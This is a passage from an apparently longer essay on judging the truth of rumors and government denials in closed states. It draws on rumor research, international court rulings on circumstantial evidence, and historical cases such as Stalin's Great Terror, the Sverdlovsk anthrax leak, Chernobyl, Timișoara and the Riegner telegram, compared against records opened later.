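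Wang and Huang (2021) studied how people react when they learn that a government denial was false. Big Think's *Study: Do people trust governments less when 'fake news' proves real?* describes their design. Participants in China read about a change to car registration rules. One group saw only a rumor about it, another saw the government's denial, and a third saw that the rumor had proved true after the government denied it. The denial made people less likely to believe the rumor. Learning that it was true reversed this effect and left people slightly less satisfied with the government.

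Three weeks later the researchers showed a rumor and a denial to the people who had seen the false denial exposed, and to a group of newcomers. The first group was much less likely to believe the new denial and less satisfied with the government. The comparison is imperfect because people who return for a second survey may differ from those taking their first. Still, the result suggests that exposing one false denial can make people less likely to believe later denials for at least three weeks. The researchers suspect the effect is stronger when the new denial resembles the old one.

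Both studies measure belief and trust. They show that a denial persuades people and that an exposed lie makes the next denial less persuasive, but they don't show how often Chinese officials deny things that are true. A reader needs that figure to use the table above. Counting exposed lies is likely to underestimate it because, as Wang and Huang point out, false denials are seldom caught in countries without independent news media or fact-checkers.

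Online reactions are also a poor guide. *Is Citizen Journalism Better than Professional Journalism for Fact Checking* (Zeng et al., 2019) found that after the explosions in Tianjin, users of the Chinese platform Weibo commonly questioned official messages debunking rumors. Such open doubt may not last. *Wedging and Chilling*, a study of an episode of online activism in China, found that official rebuttals significantly reduced how much people shared, particularly people with dissenting views, but left their beliefs largely intact. In a language model's training data, this drop in sharing could easily look as if people had stopped believing the rumor.

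### When the accused holds the evidence

Judges face a similar problem when an accused state controls the evidence. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. Three weeks later British minesweepers found 22 moored mines there, in a passage the navy had previously swept and found clear. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice (1949), which had to decide whether Albania was responsible.

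Britain argued that two Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's help. Its witness, a naval officer named Kovacic, testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto the ships shortly before the explosions. The Court sent two experts to the port to check his account, and decided that even if he had seen this, it did not prove where the mines went. It treated what other people had told him as "allegations falling short of conclusive evidence." Yugoslavia, which was not a party to the case, supplied official documents to refute the charge, and the Court admitted these only with reservations too.

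Nobody established who had laid the mines, so the case depended on whether Albania had known about them. The Court held that a state's control of its territory does not prove it knew everything that happened there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But because that control often prevents the other side from getting direct proof, the Court allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence." Those inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

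Much of the circumstantial evidence concerned how closely Albania watched the channel. Its forces had fired in the direction of British cruisers that May. The Court's experts estimated that laying the mines took at least two hours, and the nearest mine was 500 metres from a coast with lookout posts.

The Court also drew an inference from Albania's silence. After learning of the minefield, Albania sent telegrams to the United Nations protesting about British ships in its waters, but it did not complain that someone had mined those waters. It also did not open an inquiry, although Greece immediately did. A government that had just discovered someone else's mines off its coast would very probably have complained, so the silence was much more likely if Albania already knew about them. The Court concluded that Albania had known, and held it responsible.

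In *Case of Velásquez-Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988), the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights accused Honduras of the disappearance of Manfredo Velásquez. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights placed the burden of proof, in principle, on the Commission. The Commission argued that the government supported or tolerated a policy of disappearances designed to conceal and destroy the evidence. Once someone had shown that such a policy existed, indirect evidence could be enough to prove an individual case, since otherwise nobody could prove one.

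The Inter-American Court found that Honduran officials carried out or tolerated a practice of disappearances between 1981 and 1984, and that Velásquez's disappearance was part of it. It also held that a state cannot defend itself by pointing to a lack of evidence that the other side could not have obtained without the state's cooperation.

Under Bayes' rule, proof of a practice raises the prior probability that officials were behind a particular disappearance, and it makes the absence of records less surprising if they were. The proof has to come from outside the case in question. If the only sign of a cover-up is the lack of evidence for the crime, it is circular to use the cover-up to explain that lack.

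The courts set other limits. In a later judgment, the Inter-American Court accepts indirect evidence when it leads to "consistent conclusions with regard to the facts." According to the Global Health and Human Rights Database's summary of the Velásquez case, the burden of proof depends partly on how serious the charges are. The International Court of Justice likewise refused to find that Albania and Yugoslavia had plotted together, because such a serious charge required more certainty than Britain had provided.

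A language model doesn't have to reach a verdict, so it need not discard testimony that would fail in court. Even the judges in the Corfu case expressly left open whether Kovacic was telling the truth. A model can likewise describe a claim as unproven but supported by some evidence.

The legal parallel is weaker when the event is in doubt. In the Corfu case there were two damaged ships and 22 mines, and the Court used Albania's conduct to infer only what Albania knew. With a rumored massacre, the question is often whether anyone died. A government's refusal to answer may suggest that it is hiding something, but not necessarily a massacre.

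## How often rumors turn out to be true

The 30% chance that the reader gave the rumor in the earlier calculations was only an illustration. Researchers who have tried to measure how often rumors are true have found rates from under 25% to nearly 100%. The rates vary partly because rumors are more accurate in some settings than in others, and partly because the researchers collected them in very different ways.

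### What retelling does to a story

The oldest experiments measured only how much a report changes as people pass it along. In laboratory experiments that Gordon Allport and Leo Postman published in 1947, one person described a picture to a second, who repeated the description to a third, and so on. Shibutani's summary in *Rumor* is that the accounts grew shorter, a few details stood out more, and the story drifted toward what the participants already expected. Other researchers repeated the experiments and got similar results.

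A chain like this can hardly gain accuracy, because it starts with someone who has just seen the picture. It also leaves out much of what people ordinarily do with rumors, such as asking questions. DiFonzo's encyclopedia entry *Rumors* describes an experiment in which chains were more accurate when each listener could discuss the story with the teller.

Theodore Caplow's 1947 study of American soldiers in the South Pacific found that many reports became more accurate as they spread. The men were in danger and tried to check what they heard. News traveled along a few regular paths, and people who proved unreliable tended to drop out of them. The distortion Caplow did find was in numbers. This matters for reports of famines and massacres, because a rumor can be right that soldiers fired on a crowd and badly wrong about how many people died.

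This process depended partly on honest officers. According to Shibutani, the soldiers dropped details that officials denied. Doing so makes a rumor more accurate if officials mostly deny what is false, but if they deny whatever embarrasses them, it removes true details and leaves the harmless ones.

Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, planted a rumor at a girls' school about missing examinations. Students were then abruptly taken out of class, which gave the others something to explain. The rumor spread, and the researchers found no sign of distortion, but it was false from the start because they had made it up.

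Rumors can also grow. *Mass Communication and The Study of Rumor* reports that stories shrink in laboratory studies, while spontaneous rumors in field studies tend to pick up material. Shibutani gives the example of a town's reaction to the murder of a 15-year-old girl. Suspicion fell on a man who had employed her as a babysitter, and stories then developed about his absence from a party that night and his relationship with his wife. Each story would have made the case against him look stronger to someone who heard them all, although the original suspicion may have produced the later stories.

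### Rumors at work

The best-known high figure is for workplace rumors. Rochester Institute of Technology's *The Truth about Rumors and Why We Believe Them* reports that Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia found "most workplace rumors are 95 percent accurate." This could mean either that 95% of the rumors were true or that a typical rumor was right in nearly all its details.

The figure is based on surveys of employees and interviews with public relations professionals about rumors they had encountered. In a related study, *Corporate rumor activity, belief and accuracy*, DiFonzo and Bordia (2002) surveyed communications executives at Fortune 500 companies and the heads of public relations firms about rumor episodes they had experienced. They found evidence that active discussion helped make rumors more accurate. Executives probably remember a rumor that came true and caused trouble better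 than one that faded, so their recollections may make rumors look more accurate than they were.

There are still good reasons to expect workplace rumors to be accurate. Bordia and DiFonzo argue in *Rumors during organizational change* that employees are very good at finding out the facts when they want them and can get them. Many office rumors are about layoffs, restructuring and changes to people's jobs, where a comforting falsehood is of little use to employees.

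People in a closed state have much less chance to check a rumor than employees do. Employees can usually ask a manager about rumored layoffs without risking arrest, and they soon find out whether the layoffs happen. People who hear a rumor about a secret prison may wait forty years to learn whether it is true.

Distrust may also make rumors less accurate. Bordia and DiFonzo surveyed workers four times while a manufacturing division cut its workforce by half. Workers who trusted management tended to spread rumors when they were anxious or uncertain, while those who distrusted it spread them regardless. The researchers inferred that distrustful workers cared less about finding facts and more about other aims, including revenge. If citizens who distrust their government behave the same way, they may need rumors more than office workers do but hear less accurate ones.

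### What people believe and how they check it

Raymond Bauer and David Gleicher's 1953 study of word of mouth in the Soviet Union drew on interviews with refugees. *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends* cites it as finding that citizens in the Soviet bloc distrusted the official press and routinely relied on rumor instead. The finding doesn't show how often the rumors were true, and the files that might have settled that question were closed. The refugees may also have trusted Soviet newspapers less than people who stayed did.

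Belief in a rumor can change while the facts stay the same. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2015) recounts an example from Allport and Postman. Before President Roosevelt gave an address about the attack on Pearl Harbor, 69% of a group of undergraduates believed that American losses were greater than the government had said. Five days later, after the address, 46% of a similar group believed it. The drop suggests that students trusted Roosevelt, and it could have been just as large if he had been lying.

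Greenhill and Oppenheim (2017), in *Rumor Has It*, surveyed people in areas of Thailand and the Philippines affected by insurgency. Whether people accepted a rumor depended on their worldview, how threatened they felt, and whether they had heard it before. They found no evidence that education, income, age or gender made a difference. Both researchers told Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, that they expected the findings to hold elsewhere.

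None of those three influences makes a rumor true. Someone who feels threatened may live close enough to the fighting to know what is happening, but fear can also make them believe a false warning. Whether people in a conflict zone believe a rumor is therefore a poor measure of its accuracy.

People in war zones try to check what they hear. *How Narratives and Evidence Influence Rumor Belief in Conflict Zones* (Schon, 2020) draws on more than 200 interviews with Syrian refugees in Jordan and Turkey. The refugees relied on their own judgment, considered where a report came from, and discussed it with others. They usually could not separate evidence from the stories that rival elites promoted, but their checking limited what those elites could spread. The soldiers Caplow studied had more success, perhaps because they had one chain of command to ask and fewer people trying to mislead them.

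### Rumors about China's leaders

Rumors about who is gaining or losing power at the top of the Chinese Communist Party are especially hard to check. In September 2022, social media users spread a story that Xi Jinping was under house arrest after a coup. The next month the party gave him a third term as its leader.

New rumors circulated in 2025 that Xi was losing power. People pointed to his absence from a summit in Brazil, state media reports that left out his honorifics, and a supposed decline in his media presence. The Lowy Institute (2025), an Australian think tank, found these signs weak. Xi had already made three trips abroad that year, in line with his recent habits. Most official texts still emphasized his central role, and the China Media Project found that references to him were holding steady.

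The Lowy Institute also argued that the removal of such a powerful leader would probably be hard to miss. Under Mao, Liu Shaoqi ended up under house arrest, and Lin Biao died in a plane crash while fleeing the country. This kind of "I would have heard by now" argument is fairly strong here even under censorship, because a fallen leader must eventually stop appearing in the role. It is weaker in the first few days, or when a leader keeps the title but quietly loses influence.

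A leader's short absence from public view is weak evidence that he has lost power. Vladimir Putin did not appear in public for ten days in March 2015, and Twitter users spread rumors of a stroke, his death and a palace coup. On the eleventh day he spoke in public and denied the rumors of illness and death. His appearance showed that he was alive, though his denial was weak evidence that he had not been ill.

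Other political rumors in China have been right in some detail. The Diplomat's *How to Approach Political Rumors in China* describes one that followed a Politburo meeting on 29 December 2014. According to the rumor, Sun Chunlan, party secretary of Tianjin, would move to Beijing to replace the discredited Ling Jihua as head of the party's United Front department. Tianjin's mayor, Huang Xingguo, would take Sun's job, and a deputy, Wang Dongfeng, would become mayor.

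An internet group called the Xi Jinping study group quickly dismissed the story on procedural grounds, saying that Ling still held the post and that Wang would have to serve as acting mayor first. The party had not yet completed the procedure when the group objected. By 31 December officials had removed Ling, given Sun the job in Beijing, and made Huang acting party secretary. It was still unclear who would become Tianjin's permanent party secretary or its next mayor.

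More people would have known the truth about this reshuffle rumor than about the coup stories. Officials in two cities may have to prepare for a reshuffle, and any of them might talk, whereas people planning a coup have every reason to tell almost nobody. The reshuffle rumor also named people and posts, so it could have been proved false within days.

These few cases cannot show how often such rumors are right. The reshuffle rumor was worth writing about because it came true, and the coup rumors because a coup would have been sensational. A false rumor about a deputy mayor's promotion is much less likely to be recorded.

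### The rumors that go uncounted

Selective memory can considerably change the measured share of rumors that were true. Suppose 100 rumors circulate in a city and 30 of them are true. If people remember 60% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, an interviewer will later collect 18 true rumors and 14 false ones, and conclude that 56% were true.

Other collections overrepresent false rumors. In 1942 the Boston Herald began a weekly column that refuted common wartime rumors, according to Atlas Obscura's *During WWII, ‘Rumor Clinics’ Were Set Up to Dispel Morale-Damaging Gossip*. A historian who relied on the column might think wartime rumors were nearly always false.

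It is better to record rumors before anyone knows whether they are true. *Rumor Surveillance and Avian Influenza H5N1* (Samaan, Patel and colleagues, 2005) describes how the World Health Organization's Western Pacific office did this during a bird flu outbreak in early 2004. In less than six weeks, the staff logged 40 rumors, mostly from news media and the organization's own network, and followed up each one. Nine (23%) were true, including 8 of the 16 about animals but only 1 of the 24 about people. Five of the 11 rumors about mainland China were true.

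Each country's health authorities did most of the checking, although the WHO sometimes helped with laboratory tests. A government that wanted to hide an outbreak might therefore have persuaded the WHO to record a true rumor as false. If that happened, more than 23% of the rumors were true.

An earlier WHO project had almost the opposite result. *Rumors of disease in the global village* (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000) describes 246 outbreak reports that WHO circulated to health professionals between July 1997 and July 1999. In 71% of cases the first report came from an unofficial source, such as the media or an email discussion group. Only two of the 246 events could not be substantiated. The staff checked another 69 events without circulating them, and four of those were unsubstantiated.

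The staff on the earlier project had followed up only a small share of the reports they received, choosing those that seemed important for international health. The bird flu staff searched widely for rumors because missing a real outbreak would have been worse than investigating a false one. Differences like these can make rumors look almost always true or usually false, even if the people spreading them were equally reliable.

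A rumor can be strong evidence even if only 23% of such rumors prove true. Suppose a farming district had a 1% chance of bird flu before anyone heard a rumor about it, and a 23% chance afterward. The rumor's likelihood ratio would be about 30, higher than the 20 for the doctor's warning in the earlier example. The share of rumors that prove true depends partly on how common the rumored event is, so a rate measured for office layoffs cannot simply be applied to massacres.

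Many rumors are never confirmed or disproved. Zubiaga and colleagues studied 330 Twitter conversations that began with a rumor, drawn from nine news events in 2014 and 2015, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting in Paris and Putin's absence from public view. Journalists on the team judged the rumor true in 159 conversations and false in 68, and 103 remained unverified. Excluding the unverified conversations, the rumor was true in 70%. If all the unverified rumors were false, the figure would be 48%, and if all were true, it would be 79%. These percentages count conversations, several of which could concern the same rumor, and they describe only popular rumors because the team picked widely shared posts.

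News organizations also often leave rumors unresolved. Silverman found in *Lies Damn Lies Viral Content* that journalists have little incentive to return to a rumor they have reported, because it attracts the most readers when it is new.

While a rumor was unresolved, Twitter users tended to support it whether it later proved true or false. This is a problem for David Coady's claim that a rumor's survival among many hearers is a sign of its truth. Posts from news organizations usually sounded certain and cited evidence, but they often gave rise to false rumors too.

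True rumors also took less time to resolve. The median true rumor on Twitter took about 2 hours to resolve, and the median false one took more than 14. In the bird flu register, confirming a true rumor took an average of 2.7 days, and rejecting a false one took 9.3. Counting the results early therefore overstates the share of rumors that are true. A rumor that nobody has confirmed after a week should usually lose some credibility, unless confirming it is a crime.

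### When rumors have been accurate

After comparing many case studies, Shibutani concluded that a rumor's accuracy depends on how excited people are. When a minor break in routine sets people talking, they use established networks, judge reports critically, and settle on a reasonably accurate version. In a catastrophe or a mob, they relax their standards and the rumor comes to match the mood. Bored people may pass on rumors for entertainment without believing them.

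A calm group can still settle on something false. DiFonzo describes a study of prison inmates in which rumors about who was informing circulated until the group reached a consensus, which everyone then had to accept. Such agreement is little evidence that the accused prisoner was an informer. The same could happen in a village or a party office where people are afraid to be the only one who disagrees.

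Official backing does not guarantee accuracy in a crisis either. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, news media relied on statements from the mayor and the police chief to report rapes and killings in New Orleans as fact. These claims later proved unsubstantiated, according to *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*.

Rumors have tended to be accurate when people needed the truth for practical reasons and could check what they heard with someone who knew. They have tended to be inaccurate in sudden disasters, and there is little reason to expect better when the few people who know the truth are hiding it. Rumors in a closed state can fall into either group, since residents can check a story about local hunger but not one about a secret politburo vote.

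None of the studies described here logged rumors inside a closed state as they circulated and then compared them with secret files, so a model cannot use their percentages as its starting estimate for a rumored massacre. It can use them to judge which rumors deserve more credit, and it should usually be less confident about a rumor's numbers than about whether the event happened.

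## Claims later checked against opened records

Secret files sometimes become public, usually after a government falls, and historians can then compare old rumors with what officials knew at the time. Later evidence settled much of the argument over five well-known reports, about Stalin's Great Terror, an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, the Chernobyl nuclear accident, shootings in the Romanian city of Timișoara, and Germany's plan to murder the Jews of Europe.

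Reports like these usually make three claims: that something happened, what caused it, and how large it was. It helps to check them separately, because a source can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

### The Great Terror

In 1937 and 1938 Stalin's secret police, the NKVD, arrested vast numbers of Soviet citizens and shot many of them. Later leaders kept the files closed even to one another. Robert Conquest describes for the Hoover Institution a discussion in which Mikhail Gorbachev complained that under his predecessors "even members of the Politburo had no information."

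The British historian Robert Conquest wrote *The Great Terror* (1968) without access to the Soviet files. He relied heavily on memoirs and émigré accounts and defended doing so, writing that "truth can thus only percolate in the form of hearsay." He considered rumor basically the best source, though not infallible, and recommended checking rumors against each other.

The American historian J. Arch Getty objected in *Origins of the Great Purges* (1985) that such statements would be astonishing in any other field of history. Comparing rumors works only if people don't repeat them and memoirists don't read each other's books. Getty thought it "neither safe nor necessary" to rely on anecdote while archives and newspapers remained unexplored.

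Wheatcroft (1999), in *Victims of Stalinism and the Soviet Secret Police*, explains how Conquest used several sources to reach his estimate of roughly a million executions. Memoirs suggested that about one arrest in ten ended in execution, which gives 700,000 for the seven million arrests Conquest thought had taken place. One writer estimated 500,000. Another account described 70 executions a day at a Moscow prison in August 1937, and extending that rate to two years and the whole country gives about 800,000. Other sources went as high as three million.

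When the police archives opened, Getty and two colleagues set the existing estimates beside the recorded totals. Getty, Rittersporn and Zemskov (1993), in *Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-War Years*, give these figures, using the 1990 edition of Conquest's book:

| | Conquest's estimate | Archival figure | Estimate ÷ archival figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executions, 1937–38 | 1 million | 681,692 | about 1.5 |
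| Arrests, 1937–38 | 7–8 million | about 2.5 million at most | about 3 |
| People in camps and prisons, 1938 | about 8 million | 2.0 million | about 4 |
| Deaths in camps, 1937–38 | 2 million | 160,084 | about 12 |

The estimate of executions was the closest, and Wheatcroft admits that he and other critics had expected it to be further off. Some of the accuracy was luck, because two errors largely canceled out. The figure of seven million arrests was about three times too high, so the rate of one execution for every ten arrests must have been roughly three times too low.

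Getty was right to distrust the numbers. Ellman (2002), in *Soviet Repression Statistics*, agrees that unofficial sources are often very unreliable for quantities, and says they also give a one-sided picture of who was in the camps. Most of these sources came directly or indirectly from political prisoners, but in January 1939 the camp administration classed only 34.4% of prisoners as "counterrevolutionaries." Ellman points out that these categories were themselves misleading, but many memoirs can still agree with each other while leaving out most of the prisoners.

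Even before the archives opened, documents gave better estimates of the Soviet labor camps' population. In 1948 the sociologist Nicholas Timasheff used Soviet election data to estimate how many people had lost the vote, and concluded that the camps could hold only about 2 million. In 1952 the economist Jasny used a captured Soviet economic plan for 1941 to estimate that there were at most 3.5 million forced laborers. A standard work of the time put the camps' population at 10 million. The archival figure for the start of 1941 is 1.5 million, with roughly another 500,000 in prisons and labor colonies.

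Conquest was right about the nature of the violence. Wheatcroft checked the casualty figures as a young researcher and concluded that the official Soviet view was wrong and that the violence had been large enough to affect the country's population. Ellman thinks correcting the numbers does not undermine Conquest's picture of "enormous horrors."

Conquest's distrust of police records was also partly justified. Camp officials released prisoners who were about to die, and in April 1943 the head of the camp system forbade his staff to count their deaths after release. Allowing for such gaps, Ellman estimates that repression killed between 950,000 and 1.2 million people in 1937 and 1938. That is more than the police files record, but well below the 2 to 3 million Conquest suggested.

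Getty's claim that historians did not need rumor has held up less well. The most useful files were secret in 1968, so a historian who refused hearsay then would have known little about life in the cells. Historians could also be too cautious about high numbers. R. W. Davies, who worked with Wheatcroft, conceded in *Stalinist Terror*, in the London Review of Books, that their 1970s estimates of Stalinism's human cost were too low.

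### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began dying of anthrax, a disease that mainly affects livestock. Émigrés brought the first reports to the West. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes a CIA report from that October about an émigré who had heard that an accident at a germ warfare institute had killed 40 to 60 people. The CIA considered the evidence insufficient.

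In October 1979, *Possev*, a Russian émigré magazine in Frankfurt, reported that several thousand people had died after a bacteriological accident, but it placed the accident in Novosibirsk rather than Sverdlovsk. In January 1980 it published a fuller story about Sverdlovsk, which said that an explosion at a military settlement called Number 19 had released anthrax and that a north wind had carried the cloud over the village of Kashino. According to the magazine, the first deaths came on 4 April, and then 30 to 40 people died every day for a month.

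The Soviet news agency Tass blamed contaminated meat. This was possible, since anthrax was common among animals in the region. In New Scientist, the biochemist Zhores Medvedev (1980) also doubted the accident story. He found that several Western publications had repeated *Possev*'s account without naming their source, and that parts of the account were clearly false. He also argued that anthrax in the lungs kills within days, so a single cloud could not have caused a month of deaths. As late as 1988, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the CIA had consulted, called the meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax.

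Meselson changed his mind after visiting Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so the team had to reconstruct what happened from a government list of victims, gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with families.

They mapped where 66 patients had probably been in the first week of April. Sixty had been in a narrow strip about 4 km long that ran south from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility, to the edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, the most distant 50 km away.

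Five victims helped researchers date the anthrax release. They lived and worked outside the narrow strip downwind of Compound 19, a military laboratory, but had attended army reserve classes inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. Between then and the first recorded illness on 4 April, the wind blew along the strip only on that Monday. Contaminated meat would not have made people ill in a narrow line downwind of the laboratory, so the researchers concluded that anthrax had escaped from it that day.

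*Possev*'s second story was right about the military site and the wind. It mentioned Kashino, one of the six villages where animals had died, and the date it gave for the first deaths was the date of the first recorded illness. It was also right that the deaths continued for a month. Anthrax spores can survive in the lungs for weeks, and some victims fell ill more than a month after breathing them in.

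*Possev* was right about the cause but greatly overstated the death toll. Thirty to forty deaths a day for a month would be about 1,000, whereas Meselson and colleagues list 66. Soviet physicians who wrongly attributed the deaths to meat in 1988 had reported a nearly correct total of 64.

The émigré in the CIA report was close on both, but that report was top secret, and in 1980 nobody had a good reason to prefer its figure. American intelligence also heard other explanations, including a gas explosion and an explosion at a chemical factory. *Possev*'s report of an explosion was probably wrong too. Meselson and colleagues could not establish how the anthrax escaped, but Wampler and Blanton cite later information from people in the Soviet program that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

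### Chernobyl and Timișoara

At Chernobyl, the official death toll was again closer to the truth than the rumors. A reactor at the nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on Saturday 26 April 1986, and the government announced it only on Monday evening, after Scandinavian countries had detected the radiation. On Tuesday the government said two people had died. The same day UPI (1986), an American news agency, quoted a Kiev resident with contacts among hospital and rescue officials as saying the toll might have passed 2,000. On 2 May the New York Post reported a mass grave for 15,000.

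The initial death toll was 31, all firefighters and plant workers, according to Mould. Marples, in *The Chernobyl disasters*, gives the same official figure but notes a widespread belief that many more people died in the first hours and weeks. If the official figure is correct, the Kiev resident's was about 65 times too high.

American officials had reason to distrust the Soviet government, which had hidden the Chernobyl accident for two days, but some went too far. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency, told a Senate committee that the Soviet figure of two deaths was "preposterous." According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Secrecy Blamed for Exaggerated American Reports on Chernobyl Disaster*, another official said that Adelman had no special information. The spokesman for the Environmental Protection Agency said intelligence officials had seen "absolutely no reason"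 to dismiss the Soviet claim.

The larger numbers did not all measure the same thing. The Los Angeles Times' *2nd Meltdown Suspected* reported that, according to a Senate source, American intelligence put casualties at 2,000 to 3,000. That figure included the injured, but someone repeating it could easily present it as a death toll.

openDemocracy's *Chernobyl's death toll* quotes and disputes the estimate in a United Nations press release that up to 4,000 people could eventually die from radiation. Even if thousands do, this does not confirm a report that 2,000 people had died within four days.

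In Timișoara, inflated death tolls made people doubt a real massacre. On the evening of 17 December 1989, forces loyal to Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, opened fire on demonstrators in the city. Within days, foreign media were reporting between 1,000 and 12,000 deaths. The Los Angeles Times' *Upheaval in Romania* (1989) gave the residents' estimate of 2,000 to 4,500 and said nobody had independently confirmed it. A death toll as precise as 4,632 can look like the result of a count even when nobody has counted. Szabo's *Mass-media și misterul celor „4 632“ de morţi de la Timișoara* examines that figure and finds a great discrepancy between the events and the media's reports of them.

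There also seemed to be physical proof, as television stations around the world showed rows of bodies from apparent mass graves. According to an account reproduced on the website The Archive of the Romanian Revolution of December 1989 (2013), people had dug the bodies out of a paupers' cemetery, and some still had autopsy scars. One famous picture appeared to show a mother and baby killed by the same bullet, but the woman had died of alcoholism and the baby was not hers.

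The historian Christian Delporte told the International Business Times that people expected such images because Ceaușescu was "such a bloody dictator." That was a reason to think he might order a massacre, but it was not evidence of whose bodies these were. The story of the mass grave lasted until late January.

The Archive of the Romanian Revolution of December 1989 argues that the false numbers have tended to obscure the massacre that did take place. According to the website, a colonel named Ghircoias removed the bodies of 43 demonstrators from the city's morgue after the shootings, and a refrigerated truck took them to the outskirts of Bucharest for cremation. He was also in charge of destroying hospital records. The full death toll was higher than 43. In January 1990 searchers found an actual mass grave, but the discovery received little coverage.

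The cover-up may have helped create the false evidence. Hundreds of people were digging for missing friends and relatives, some of whose bodies may have been among those the regime had burned. When they found other bodies, it would have been natural to assume these were the victims.

### The Riegner telegram

In early August 1942 Gerhart Riegner, the World Jewish Congress's representative in Geneva, brought the American consulate a German businessman's report that Germany was considering a plan to deport all the Jews under its control to the east and exterminate them. According to the telegram reproduced in WordDisk's *Riegner Telegram*, the killing was planned for the autumn, and one method under discussion was prussic acid, a poison. Riegner added that the informant was said to have close connections with the highest German authorities and that his reports were generally reliable, but warned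 that he could not confirm the information himself.

American diplomats disagreed about the Riegner report. Howard Elting, at the Geneva consulate, thought it "may well contain an element of truth," according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Riegner Telegram*. Leland Harrison, who headed the American legation in Bern, forwarded it with a note saying it had the "earmarks of war rumor inspired by fear" (reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *The Riegner Report*).

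Riegner had cited recent deportations of Jews from France and elsewhere as support for the report. Harrison thought the deportees' real misery from violence, hunger and disease could have inspired the rumor without any plan to kill them all. This was a reasonable point about the deportations, since frightened people might have told such a story whether or not such a plan existed. But fear among refugees does not easily explain why a German businessman with high connections would pass on a plan that mentioned a particular poison.

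State Department officials in Washington shared Harrison's disbelief and did not forward Riegner's message to its addressee, Stephen Wise, the president of the World Jewish Congress. They cited "the apparently unsubstantiated nature of the information," according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. One of them, Elbridge Durbrow, also mentioned the allegation's "fantastic nature," according to an article on Brewminate. Historians often connect this kind of disbelief with false atrocity stories from the First World War, which had made officials wary of new ones. The Brewminate article also suggests a less innocent motive, the worry among some diplomats that the news would increase pressure to admit Jewish refugees to the United States.

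Wise received the message anyway on 28 August, through a British member of Parliament. Riegner kept collecting first-hand reports, and in November four sworn statements reached the State Department that fully supported the earlier reports, according to a later account on Jewish Virtual Library.

The telegram, which officials found too fantastic to believe, understated how far the killing had gone. It warned that the killing was about to begin, but the Jewish Foundation for the Righteous notes that mass murder had been under way since June 1941.

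### Testing the pattern

One plausible hypothesis is that such testimony tends to get the kind of event right and its size wrong. The table compares the five cases on both points.

| Case | Early testimony | Official account | Did it happen? | What caused it? | How large was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Terror, 1937–38 | Mass arrests and killings; Conquest inferred about 1 million executions | Successive leaders kept the files closed | Yes | Stalin's police, as witnesses said | 681,692 recorded executions; about a quarter as many prisoners as Conquest thought |
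| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Military germ accident; 40–60 dead in one report, thousands in others | Tainted meat; 64 dead | Yes | Anthrax escaped from a military site, as most émigrés said | 66 listed deaths |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | More than 2,000 dead within days | Two dead | Yes | Reactor explosion, which nobody disputed | 31 initial deaths |
| Timișoara, 1989 | Security forces killed thousands | Officials removed bodies and destroyed records | Yes | Regime forces shot demonstrators, as residents said | At least 43 dead, but far fewer than reported |
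| Riegner telegram, 1942 | Germany planned to kill all Jews under its control | Germany hid the plan; American officials suspected a rumor | Yes | German state policy, as the informant said | The killing had already begun, over a year earlier than reported |

The hypothesis fits these cases fairly well. The main event was real in all five, and the leading account of its cause was broadly right. The best-known figures were too high in four of them, by factors of 1.5 to about 65.

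One likely reason is that a witness can see an arrest, a sick neighbor or soldiers firing on a crowd, but someone has to work out a national death toll from what a few people saw, as Conquest did with one prison's executions in one month. Numbers also change in retelling, as Caplow found among soldiers. If officials have destroyed the records, there may be nothing to correct the numbers against, although statisticians can sometimes estimate deaths that nobody recorded.

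It would be a mistake to shrink every unofficial number by the same factor, because how someone arrived at a number is a better guide to how wrong it might be. Dividing each one by ten would improve the estimates for Chernobyl and for *Possev*'s thousand deaths, but it would also turn the CIA's 40 to 60 deaths at Sverdlovsk into four to six, and Conquest's million executions into 100,000, which is far too low.

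Official numbers need the same treatment. The Soviet government falsely blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on tainted meat and hid the Chernobyl accident, but its death counts for both were much closer to the truth than the best-known rumors were. It would have been wrong to conclude from the lie about meat that the official figure of 64 deaths at Sverdlovsk must also be false.

The perfect score for whether the event happened depends on counting each case as one claim. Several smaller claims within the cases were false. There was no accident in Novosibirsk of the kind *Possev* first described. No second Chernobyl reactor melted down, though a Pentagon official said satellite photographs suggested one had. The mother and baby in Timișoara had not died from one bullet. Counting every separate claim would lower the success rate, and the exact rate would depend on how finely the claims were divided.

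Even without that problem, five successes would be weak evidence about the general rate. If only 55% of such reports were true, five chosen at random would all be true about 5% of the time, so a rate that low would be hard to rule out.

These five were not chosen at random either. True reports are again easier to collect than false ones, because investigators can find bodies and survivors only where a massacre took place. Some false allegations do become famous, such as the American claim in the 1980s that Soviet allies were using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Wampler and Blanton say that investigators eventually found it unsubstantiated. Replacing one of the five cases with yellow rain would have cut the success rate from 100% to 80% without changing how reliable such reports are.

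## Samizdat and recorded witness testimony

Rumors are hard to check partly because, by the time one reaches a historian, nobody may know who told it first or what that person said. Samizdat, the privately copied writing of the Soviet bloc, leaves typescripts that readers can compare, and a recorded interview preserves the witness's own words. Often somebody also collected the material by a method that outsiders can examine. A careful method doesn't guarantee that a report is true, but it helps readers judge the report by more than whether it sounds plausible.

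### How the Chronicle collected its reports

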